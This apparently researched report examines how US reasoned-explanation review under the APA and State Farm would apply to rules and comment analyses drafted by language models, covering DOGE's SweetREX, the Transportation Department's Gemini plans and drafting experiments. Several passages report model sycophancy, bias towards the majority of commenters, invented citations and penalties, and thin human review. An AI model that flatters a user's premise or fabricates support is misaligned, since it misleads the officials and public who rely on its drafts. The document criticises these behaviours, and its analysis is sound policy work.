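# AI-Drafted Rules and AI-Generated Public Comments under Reasoned-Explanation Review in the United States

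## What must a US agency do and say before a rule will stand?

Federal agencies write much of the law in the United States. Congress passes a statute in broad terms, and an agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fills in the detail with rules that have the force of law. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how agencies make those rules and how courts review them. For most rules, the agency must publish a proposal, take public comments, and give reasons for the final rule. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and a court can throw it out because the reasons are inadequate, even if the agency had the authority to adopt it.

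Software can now do much of this work. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Given a written instruction (a prompt), it produces new text a fragment at a time. It can draft a rule, summarize or write ten thousand comments, and produce a fluent justification for a position whether or not the facts support it. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review note, points out that even the designers of many machine-learning systems cannot explain why a particular input leads to a particular output.

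According to Dooling and Ascher, in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act*, the EPA has said it will use AI to help review public comments, and the Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft rules with Gemini. Congress wrote the APA long before such tools existed, so its existing requirements apply to them.

### One rule, from proposal to court

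An SEC rule on share repurchases, meant to give investors more information about why companies buy back their own stock, went through every stage. Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, counted the rule's paperwork.

Under section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must cite the agency's legal authority and set out either the terms of the proposed rule or the subjects and issues involved. The SEC's December 2021 proposal ran to 102 double-spaced pages, 81 of which were justification.

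Next the agency must let "interested persons" send in written data, views or arguments. The SEC evaluated 183 unique comments, and its commissioners and staff held 20 meetings with members of the public. Comments are not votes, so one engineer's letter may give an agency a reason to change a rule when a million others give it none.

Large dockets attract several kinds of comment that people often confuse. Mass comments are large numbers of identical or nearly identical comments, usually prepared by a campaign and sent in by its supporters. A falsely attributed comment carries the name of a person who did not write or approve it. A computer-generated comment contains text written by software, but it may still come from a real person. A farmer who asks ChatGPT to put her objections into better English, for example, has sent a computer-generated comment without deceiving anyone. The categories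 can overlap. If a campaign used software to write a different letter for each of fifty thousand names on a marketing list, without asking those people, the comments would be both computer-generated and falsely attributed, even if no two were alike.

When an agency issues a final rule, Section 553(c) requires it to act "after consideration of the relevant matter presented" and to include in the rule "a concise general statement of their basis and purpose". A court can read the statement, but outsiders rarely see the consideration, which happens inside the agency. Much of the argument over AI in rulemaking is about how far the statement can prove that the agency considered that material.

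In practice, the "concise" statement has grown into the preamble, a long explanation that the agency publishes with the rule. The agency must also use it to answer significant comments, which are those raising a point that, if true, could change the rule. Of the 209 pages in the SEC's final rule, 30 contained changes to regulations and forms, and the other 179 gave reasons and responses. An agency must normally publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

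Congress exempted interpretative rules, general statements of policy and rules of internal organisation from notice and comment, along with rules on matters such as military affairs, grants and contracts. An agency may also skip the procedure for "good cause" if it finds that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but it must publish that finding with brief reasons.

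The last stage is the lawsuit. Under section 706(2)(A) of the U.S. Code's *Scope of review* (2011), a court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Lawyers call this arbitrary-and-capricious review, or sometimes "hard look" review. The court works from the administrative record, the materials before the agency when it decided, and normally hears no new evidence.

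The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, challenged the SEC's rule in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In autumn 2023 a unanimous panel found the rule arbitrary because the SEC had not responded to the challengers' comments, done a proper cost-benefit analysis, or shown that improperly motivated repurchases were a genuine problem. The court gave the agency thirty days to fix these defects and vacated the rule when it failed to.

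Phillips and Moffa think the SEC could easily have answered these points from its internal memoranda and emails, and they argue that courts should let agencies do so. They report an average reversal rate of 46% across the main empirical studies up to 2022, and 32.5% for the EPA alone. These rates cover only rules challenged in court, so they overstate the risk to an ordinary rule. Agencies have still reacted defensively, increasing the number of Federal Register pages per rule from about two in the 1970s to ten. However, Moffa's earlier research found no significant link between preamble length and a rule's chance of surviving in court.

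As early as 1993, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, observed that courts "not infrequently" sent rules back because the agency had answered comments poorly or explained itself incompletely. It asked judges not to demand more justification than necessary.

### Airbags, seatbelts and the four failures

The leading case on what courts look for when they review a rule is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) (*State Farm*). It concerned a requirement that cars have "passive restraints", which protect people in a car without their having to do anything. Over some 60 rulemaking notices, the government had imposed, amended, rescinded and reimposed the requirement. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in either airbags or automatic seatbelts, whichever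 they chose, from model year 1982. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

In 1981, under a new administration and with the car industry in difficulty, NHTSA withdrew the requirement before it took effect. The agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict a significant gain in safety, and that a cost of about $1 billion was therefore unreasonable. Insurers sued to challenge the withdrawal.

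The Supreme Court described the review as narrow and said that a judge must not substitute his or her own judgment for the agency's. But the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". This is the reasoned-explanation requirement. Normally, the Court held, a rule is arbitrary and capricious if the agency:

1. relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
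2. entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
3. gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it; or
4. reached a conclusion so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it.

NHTSA had failed in the second way. If detachable belts would not work, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which the agency still considered effective. Its explanation did not discuss that option. All nine justices agreed on this point.

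The justices split five to four over whether NHTSA had adequately explained its decision on automatic seat belts, which shows how close such judgments can be. Surveys found that drivers with automatic belts used them at more than double the usual rate, but those drivers had chosen their cars, and the cars would not start with the belts undone. The Supreme Court left NHTSA to decide whether the surveys applied to other drivers. The majority faulted the agency, however, for failing to address inertia. Because an automatic belt keeps working until somebody unhooks it, people who only occasionally buckle a manual belt might well end up wearing an automatic one. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four, thought the agency's explanation was "by no means a model" but adequate. No justice disputed that an agency may act under uncertainty, but the majority wanted NHTSA to explain why the uncertainty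 justified withdrawing the requirement.

After losing, NHTSA had to reconsider its decision and explain it, but it could have reached the same result. The government did change course. The Justice Department told the Court in a later brief that the Secretary of Transportation had adopted a new standard requiring passive restraints in all new cars, phased in from September 1986.

### Only the reasons given at the time

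Lawyers defending the withdrawal offered the Court reasons for rejecting airbags, including the difficulty of fitting them in small cars and the risk of public hostility. The justices refused to consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them when it acted.

That refusal goes back to the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While a utility holding company was reorganising, its managers bought some of its preferred shares. The SEC found no fraud, yet it would not let them convert those shares into stock in the new company as other holders could. It relied on principles of fairness that it took from court decisions, but the Court found that the decisions established no such principle. The SEC then argued that its expertise in reorganisations supported the order. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground because the agency had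 not relied on it when making the decision. Congress had given this judgment to the SEC, and judges who supplied the missing reasons would be making the decision themselves.

The SEC took the matter up again and reached the same result, this time basing it on its experience and the statute's standards. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. The managers lost in the end, on the same facts, because the agency had given different reasons. The Court also required agencies to state their grounds clearly enough for a court to understand them without guessing.

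The Supreme Court applied this standard in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country unlawfully as children, and made them eligible for work permits and certain benefits. In 2017 the acting head of the department ended DACA in a short memorandum because the Attorney General had concluded that it was unlawful. Nine months later, with lawsuits under way, her successor issued a second memorandum that added policy reasons.

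Although everyone agreed that the department could end the programme, the Supreme Court considered only the reasons in the first memorandum. An agency whose reasons fall short can explain its original reasoning more fully, or it can make a new decision with new reasons and follow whatever procedure that requires, but it cannot add new reasons to the old decision. Justice Kavanaugh objected that this rule should restrict only what lawyers argue in court, and that courts should consider an agency head's own explanation. The majority answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". Reasons given late may be only litigating positions, and the public has had no chance to respond to them in time.

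Judged on its first memorandum alone, the department lost because it had made the same error as NHTSA. The Attorney General had objected to the benefits. That objection gave no reason to end the protection from deportation, but the memorandum did not discuss keeping the protection without the benefits. The department also had not considered how far people had arranged their lives around the programme.

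### When an agency changes its mind

These requirements don't prevent an agency from changing its policy. For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had permitted a single, fleeting expletive on live television. In 2004 it announced that even one could be indecent, and applied the new view to two broadcasts of a music awards show. An appeals court said the FCC needed a fuller justification because the policy had changed.

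In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position and must have good reasons for the new policy. It need not convince a court that these reasons are better than the reasons for the old policy. The agency need only believe that the new policy is better, "which the conscious change adequately indicates". The agency may have to do more if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or upsets people who relied on the old policy. The majority thus refers to what the agency knows and believes, but infers the belief from the act of changing.

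The Court applied this doctrine again in 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. The Food and Drug Administration had refused to let companies market flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes, and an appeals court held that the agency had changed its requirements after telling applicants what to submit. The justices unanimously set that ruling aside because they found the refusals sufficiently consistent with the agency's earlier guidance.

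### How far courts defer

Courts defer to agencies on facts, predictions and policy, but they decide for themselves what a statute means. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Bolinder (2026) argues in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* that courts must settle what the statute means before they ask whether the agency's decision was arbitrary.

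Where deference applies, courts give agencies considerable room. *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) concerned rules on who may own broadcast stations, which the FCC must review every four years. According to Willamette Law Online's *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the review must consider the effect on ownership by women and minorities. The FCC relaxed the rules in 2017 on thin evidence about that effect. According to The Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021), the FCC won because it had repeatedly asked for information, commenters had supplied little, and it had considered what there was. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, reported that Justice Kavanaugh's opinion for a unanimous Court required only that an agency act within a "zone of reasonableness".

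Justice Kavanaugh went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court faulted the study for not adequately covering the extra drilling and refining that the line might bring. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, and the majority told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how deep and broad such a study should be. The case arose under an environmental statute with its own procedure, so it does not settle how much a preamble must contain, but like *Prometheus* it favors deference to agencies.

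*Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) points the other way. The EPA had issued a single plan for 23 states to cut smog-forming pollution that drifts across state lines. Commenters asked whether its emission limits would still make sense if some of those states dropped out, and lower courts soon took out twelve, at least temporarily. Five justices put the plan on hold while the litigation continued, because the EPA had probably not given a reasoned answer to that question. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the EPA had explained how it set the limits, and that the method did not appear to depend on how many states took part. The justices thus disagreed over whether the agency had to answer the question explicitly or whether its published method could supply the answer.

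## How are agencies using language models to write and repeal rules?

For years before language models arrived, federal agencies used AI for supporting tasks in rulemaking, mostly to translate documents, analyse data and sort public comments. Since 2025, some officials have planned to let models choose which rules to repeal, write the proposals, answer the comments and draft the final rules. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has cut the federal workforce while trying to rescind many regulations, and has turned to AI to do more with fewer people.

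Most of the public evidence concerns plans, sales pitches and pilots. As of late 2026, no agency appears to have said that a language model drafted any of its published rules.

### The plan to rescind half of all federal regulations

The largest plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk first led. In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained a DOGE slide presentation about an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". According to the Post's story, excerpted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, DOGE wanted to run about 200,000 federal regulations through the tool and expected to cut roughly 100,000 of them because no statute required them any longer. It aimed to finish by January 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration. Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate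 unnecessary federal regulations* reported that agencies had until September 2025 to complete their lists of rules to eliminate.

DOGE said the tool would cut the staff hours for this work by 93%. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) later released its copies of the slides, published as *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), which include a table of hours per section of a regulation. DOGE assumed that lawyers working by hand would need ten hours to draft a proposal, ten to analyse and answer over 100,000 comments, and ten to draft the final rule. With the tool, they would need half an hour for each draft and 12 minutes for the comments.

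In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis, two lawyers at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, instead describe the 12 minutes as the time DOGE allowed a person to review a proposed repeal. They also calculate that DOGE allowed 0.01 seconds of review per comment, which fits HUD's table because 12 minutes spread over 100,000 comments is about 0.007 seconds each. On either reading, nobody could read the comments in the time allowed, so staff would see only the software's analysis of them.

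The starting estimate also looks doubtful. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions about comment review "wildly incorrect", since the work often took weeks even on rules that the department wanted out quickly. If so, the job DOGE planned to do in those 12 minutes was much bigger than it realised.

In February 2026, Ascher and Lewis noted that the wave of repeals expected by January had not reached the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews important rules before agencies publish them. They described the fate of both the proposal and DOGE as unknown. In The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025), a former head of OIRA had already described DOGE as dead, but she argued that the administration had kept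 DOGE's preference for speed over durable rules.

### How SweetREX works

DOGE's tool had a nickname, SweetREX, after its creator Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate. He was a third-year economics undergraduate, according to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*. DOGE pitched it to HUD in the summer of 2025 as a means of "regulation extermination". The legal group Democracy Forward obtained HUD's documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and they include a detailed guide for the employees who were to use the tool. The process runs as follows:

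1. The software collects each section of a regulation, together with the text of the statutes that authorise it.
2. A language model, working under more than 8,000 words of prompts, tests the section against nine criteria. It fills in a spreadsheet row stating whether a statute requires the section, which clauses to delete and why.
3. Policy staff go down the spreadsheet and mark each finding "agree" or "disagree", or exclude the section from the exercise. They can also restore single clauses or mark extra ones for deletion.
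4. Agency lawyers upload the spreadsheet. The software returns a marked-up regulation and two draft documents: a notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites comments, and a direct final rule, a faster route for changes that nobody is likely to oppose.
5. Lawyers edit the drafts and send them to OIRA.
6. When the comment period closes, the software groups the comments into arguments, and the lawyers select the ones they want in the final rule.
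7. The software emails a draft of the final rule within a few minutes, for staff to edit and submit.

DOGE drew the nine criteria from an executive order and the *Loper Bright* decision. Some are legal, such as whether a rule has a clear basis in the best reading of its statute. Others call for policy judgment, such as whether a rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits, or whether it impedes innovation. But DOGE listed only statutory texts as inputs for the model, and at the time of the pitch the software could produce only a "basic" estimate of economic impact. A model can generate confident claims about costs without any evidence, but under *State Farm* those claims would need support in the administrative record.

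DOGE told reviewers that proposed eliminations were "the default case". The guide also made deletion easier, since employees who agreed with a deletion had nothing to explain. Those who wanted to keep a section the model had labelled unnecessary were to write three or four sentences, ideally showing why the agency's core mission, the law or the integrity of a programme required it. Those who wanted to delete a section the model would have kept needed only about one sentence. An unnamed person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that the model could also bias the results, because language models tend to produce the result a user seems to want.

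Under this design, people could overrule any finding, and their explanations went into the draft preamble. One slide assigned lawyers to "review and re-write" the proposals. But DOGE also told them to choose which arguments they believed belonged in the final rule, while the law requires an agency to answer every significant comment.

It is much harder to establish what SweetREX did. In its July 2025 slides, DOGE claimed that the tool had completed decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations and had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders. The CFPB figure does not show how many of those texts became published rules. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which also drew on the Post's reporting, noted that the tool had misunderstood statutes.

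FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents or the Federal Register whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule on SweetREX's recommendation, and the department did not answer questions about whether it had deployed the tool. Congress has required agencies since 2022 to publish an inventory of their current and planned uses of AI, and HUD's inventory does not include SweetREX.

### The Transportation Department and Gemini

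The Transportation Department went further than HUD in that its own leaders embraced the idea. ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on internal records and interviews with six employees, that the department planned to draft its rules with Google's Gemini. The department's rules help keep aircraft in the air and gas pipelines from exploding.

More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. Attendees said that the presenter told them Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, and that he called most preamble text "word salad". He asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords, and got back something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it lacked the regulatory text, the legally binding part. The presenter said staff would catch the model's mistakes, and one listener concluded that their job would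 be to proofread.

At a January meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days for turning an idea into a draft ready for OIRA. He thought this was feasible because Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. According to the meeting notes, he told colleagues that a rule did not have to be perfect, or even very good: "We want good enough." He also called the department the "point of the spear" and the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI.

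Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to check the drafts. Zerzan may have exaggerated how far the plan had got. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted his "point of the spear" claim, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

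An employee briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which it had not yet published. ProPublica did not give the rule's name or subject, so readers of the Federal Register cannot identify it or tell whether the FAA has since published it. In May, *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a survey for the consumer group Public Citizen, still described the department's Gemini rules in the future tense. By August, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026), agencies were using or testing AI in rulemaking mainly to manage comments. The Transportation Department was among them, with software that categorises comments and detects their sentiment.

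So agencies may either have held back from publishing model-drafted rules or have published some without saying so. If an agency edits a model's draft and issues it under its own name, nothing in the finished rule shows that a model drafted it.

### Virginia's review

Virginia used AI for a similar purpose but gave it a narrower job. On 11 July 2025, the state began a pilot in which "agentic" AI, software that carries out a series of steps on its own, would review regulations across the state government (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51*, 2025). The startup Vulcan Technologies supplied the AI.

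The software traces each regulation to the statute that authorizes it and checks whether that authority is still valid. Vulcan's Jones described it to Reason as a neutral "administrative lawyer in a box". The governor's order also told each agency to use AI to look for redundancy, and agencies then decide what to cut.

Before the pilot started, Virginia officials had already cut regulatory requirements by 26.8% by reviewing the state's code by hand, line by line, according to Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025). As Youngkin's term ended, the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management reported that it had streamlined 35% of the state's regulations, removed over 12 million words from guidance documents and, by its own estimate, saved Virginians more than $1.4 billion a year. The office credited the AI with speeding up the work but did not isolate its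 contribution. If the two percentages measure the same thing, about three quarters of the reduction came before the pilot.

Virginia's experience therefore provides little evidence of how well a model can judge regulations. Its design does have an advantage over SweetREX, because officials who have already reviewed rules by hand can compare a model's findings with their own and notice when it misreads a statute. HUD's staff had no such baseline and started from a spreadsheet already filled in with deletions. Virginia's agencies also answer to state law, so federal courts have not had to review the results under the APA.

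### What the White House has told agencies to do

The administration's instructions on AI tell agencies to use more of it. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House, urged them to adopt AI more widely and set out policies on governance and public trust. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for faster adoption. An executive order that month directed agencies to buy AI that is "ideologically neutral" and "truth-seeking", as reported in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). ProPublica found that none of the AI instructions issued in 2025 explicitly called for AI to write regulations.

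Agencies are under instructions to repeal rules quickly. DOGE used several of these instructions as selling points at HUD, noting that the president had given agencies 60 days to produce a plan for cutting regulations and expected them to remove ten for each new one. In an April 2025 memorandum, the president urged agencies to use the "good cause" exception to repeal, without notice and comment, rules they considered unlawful.

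OMB repeated that advice in October 2025 in memorandum M-25-36, by Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head. The memorandum shortened OIRA's review of deregulatory actions. According to a chronology on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, it also established a presumption that public consultation requirements should not apply to such actions, and noted that a rule granting an exemption can take effect immediately. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* adds that Clark offered presumptive waivers of several analyses that agencies must normally do.

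Agencies can follow the October memorandum without using AI, but the two sets of instructions affect each other in practice. If a model drafts a repeal and the agency invokes good cause, the public first sees the text when the repeal is final. Commenters then have no chance to catch an invented fact or a misread statute before the repeal takes effect.

### What agencies and their defenders say about human review

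Nobody in government has publicly proposed issuing rules that no person has looked at. DOGE repeatedly told agencies that their policy and legal teams would "make all the decisions". Its former general counsel has since written that human lawyers and policy experts still need to do substantial work after the software finishes. The EPA says its AI-assisted handling of comments requires human supervision and input throughout.

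Some supporters of deregulation treat these assurances as a condition for using the tools. In *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025), the Americans for Prosperity Foundation welcomed AI as a way to search the regulatory code for duplication and departures from statutes. It called DOGE's insistence on human decisions "a sage warning" and asked whether agencies would heed it. The foundation also argued that agencies should be careful because a judge can withdraw and correct an opinion that contains invented material, but an agency usually has to rely on the reasoning it published with the rule.

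The time DOGE budgeted fits poorly with its assurances. Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, calculates in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that DOGE proposed to delete half of all federal regulations with 7% of the usual human involvement. She thinks half an hour of a lawyer's time per rule is absurdly little. She also objects to the phrase "human in the loop", the usual name for a person who supervises an automated process, because it reduces officials to checking decisions they should make themselves.

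Staffing cuts make even that role harder to fill. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with few privileges and continuous monitoring. Rojas was talking about government AI in general, not rulemaking, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for human involvement at the same event. But a rulemaking office that has lost its lawyers faces the same shortage.

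### A scale of uses

How much human review a rule needs depends on what the agency has asked the model to do. Dooling lists proposed uses for regulators, from finding rules that refer to repealed statutes to having a model write an entire rule and publishing it after a cursory look. The scale below builds on her list, adds the choice of which rules to repeal, and orders the uses by how much of the agency's judgment the model supplies. One system can work at several levels, as SweetREX does at levels 2, 4 and 5. Level 6 is rubber-stamping, in which an agency adopts a model's output without any review that could change it.

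| Level | What the model does | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding | Locates outdated cross-references and citations to repealed statutes | Part of Virginia's check of regulations against statutes |
| 2. Sorting | Groups comments by argument, topic or sentiment | In use at the Transportation Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| 3. Editing | Suggests changes to a rule or preamble that staff have written | Proposed; no well-documented case |
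| 4. Recommending | Advises which rules to keep or repeal, and gives reasons | SweetREX at HUD; Virginia's pilot |
| 5. Drafting | Writes the first version of the rule and preamble, which staff then revise | Transportation Department plan and one unpublished FAA rule; the later stages of SweetREX |
| 6. Rubber-stamping | Writes the whole rule and preamble, which the agency publishes without meaningful review | No confirmed case |

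## Would an AI-drafted rule pass if the court read only its text?

A model-drafted rule should survive review of its text alone if its preamble deals with the evidence, answers the significant comments and explains the agency's choice. This section sets aside who or what drafted the rule and whether that matters legally. The most direct public test of whether a model can write such a preamble used a model that is now about two years old.

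### The baggage-refund experiment

In *AI-Generated Regulation*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, Raso (2025) gave a model a rulemaking task the Transportation Department had already done and compared the results. In July 2021 the department had proposed requiring airlines to refund the fee for a checked bag that arrived more than 12 hours after a domestic flight or 25 hours after an international one. It received about 29 comments, including 14 from airlines, four from consumer groups and two from ticket agents. Airlines wanted longer deadlines, and consumer groups wanted shorter ones.

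Raso uploaded the proposal and all the substantive comments to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave it one-sentence prompts, such as "Draft a final rule responding to the comments on the proposed rule". Rewording the prompts did not change the output. He then repeated this with only four comments, two from airline associations and two from the consumer side.

| | Department's final rule | Model, all comments | Model, four comments |
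|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic deadline | 12 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| International deadline | 15 hours, or 30 for flights over 12 hours long | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| Clock starts | When the passenger can leave the plane | When the passenger reports the bag missing | When the passenger can leave the plane |
| Clock stops | When the passenger has the bag, or the airline delivers it to an agreed place | Also when the airline tells the passenger that the bag is ready at the airport | When the passenger has the bag, or it reaches a place the passenger chose and the airline gives notice |

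The first draft looked like a final rule, but Raso found that it read more like a short summary of one. The department had explained why it rejected the arguments on each side. It reasoned that airlines on infrequent routes could hire couriers to meet the deadline, and that a much shorter deadline might remove airlines' reason to hurry, since they would already owe the refund. The model's draft justified its deadlines of 18 and 30 hours in two sentences, which referred to airlines' "operational challenges" and the concerns of "various stakeholders". It included no reason for rejecting the consumer groups' case. Under *State Farm*, a court could hardly find a rational connection between the evidence and the choice in that explanation.

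The model's regulatory text defined a significantly delayed bag by counting 18 hours from the flight's arrival, but a later section counted them from the passenger's report. The preamble included a fine of $100 a day for late refunds, with no legal authority or evidence for the figure. The regulatory text stopped mid-sentence, before the section on penalties.

Raso worried most about the direction of the changes, because every change that the model recommended after reading all the comments favoured the airlines, which had sent the most. When it read only four comments, its draft moved back towards the department's rule. He concluded that the number of comments on one side may sway a model, although comments are not votes. His test can't quite establish that, because cutting some 25 comments removed arguments as well as numbers. The second draft was also stricter on airlines than the department's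 rule, giving them 15 hours on long international flights where the department allowed 30. But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) supports his suspicion, citing earlier research in which models that summarised people's opinions risked over-representing the majority.

A court reading only the text would not see this kind of error. The model wrote, as agencies do, that it had set the deadlines after "careful consideration of public comments", and nothing in the draft suggested that it might have based them on how many commenters took each side.

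Raso got better results when he asked for summaries of the comments. These generally captured the main points, and he thought that, with human review, they could save staff a good deal of time and make them less likely to overlook an argument.

### What newer tests add

Current models are far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By late 2026, a model could read thousands of pages at once, look up sources, run calculations, and check and revise its own draft over several hours. An agency that repeated the experiment today would very probably get a longer, better-argued preamble that did not contradict itself or stop before the end. Raso expected such improvement and called his report a snapshot. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a current model, so the newer evidence comes from related tasks.

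In the largest of these tests, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments people had sent on 558 real proposed rules with five models' answers on how those rules should change. Depending on the model, only 18% to 30% of its points matched one a real commenter had made. People concentrated on the parts of a proposal that mattered to them, while the models commented on nearly all of it. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, opposed the proposal in 5% of its points, compared with 30% for people, and most of its arguments were about procedure. Three quarters of labour unions' points were about safety, compared with 6% of the models'.

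Most of the models also sided with government commenters more often than with any other group, and least often with unions. An agency that asked such a model to find weaknesses in its own proposal might miss the objections that opponents would later bring to court. However, the researchers measured how closely the models' output resembled human comments, and a model can make a sound point that no commenter thought of. The strongest model they tested was GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, which is no longer close to the best available models.

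Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, tested how more recent models summarize comments. They gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models 1,260 comments on an Agriculture Department proposal about what shops must stock if they accept food stamps. On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled, the four models correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the proposal 93% to 96% of the time. But they sorted the arguments very differently. Gemini and GPT-5.4 found about 235 themes on average, and the other two found about 150. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two models' lists of themes averaged 0.03, compared with 0.13 between lists from the same model given differently worded prompts.

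Some of that gap exists only because two models may give the same argument different names. Still, the officials who draft the responses may see only a table of themes, and the choice of model affects which arguments appear in it. If a significant comment is grouped into a broad category, the preamble may not answer it, and a high score on support and opposition doesn't rule that out.

Researchers have also begun to test models on drafting other kinds of legal document. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compares patent applications by a skilled human drafter with those of several generations of models, and *PLawBench* (2026) includes court pleadings. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) rates models as impressive at drafting private legal documents but still limited at drafting law. Specialised products may not do better. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold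 (2026) put 110 questions about the European Union's AI Act to three general assistants and five specialised ones, and found that specialist development did not guarantee better answers.

### How model errors match the *State Farm* failures

Ascher and Lewis argue that the known weaknesses of language models closely resemble the four *State Farm* failures. For example, because a model predicts likely words, it can cite a source that looks real but doesn't exist. If a finding rests on such a source, the agency's explanation lacks evidence and may contradict the evidence in the record.

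When an AI-drafted rule misses an alternative, the cause is often the request. A model told to draft a repeal will argue for repeal and may not mention a narrower change that would keep most of the benefit. A long record makes this worse if the model overlooks the one comment that proposed the change. NHTSA made the same error when it failed to consider requiring airbags, and a court would treat the error the same way whether a person or a model made it.

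Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its prompt, is harder to see in the finished text. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, a model may treat a premise the user introduced early in a conversation as settled and shape everything afterwards around it. An official who begins with "this rule has failed" can end up with a preamble that doesn't address whether it has. A judge would notice only if the record contained contrary evidence missing from the preamble. Instructions can reduce the problem. In the essay's example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally declined to argue plainly wrong legal positions when told to be candid.

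A prompt can also introduce a factor that Congress ruled out. DOGE's repeal tool, for example, weighed private costs against public benefits. The Clean Air Act does not allow the EPA to consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, so a model that applied DOGE's criterion to one of those standards would produce an unlawful reason, even if the explanation were well written.

People make all these mistakes too, but fluent prose makes them harder to catch because readers tend to trust confident text. The essay suggests asking a model the same question several times, since differing answers reveal uncertainty. It also advises agencies not to use a model where checking the output would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but would struggle to verify a model's answer that it is consistent with all of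 them.

### False citations in government documents

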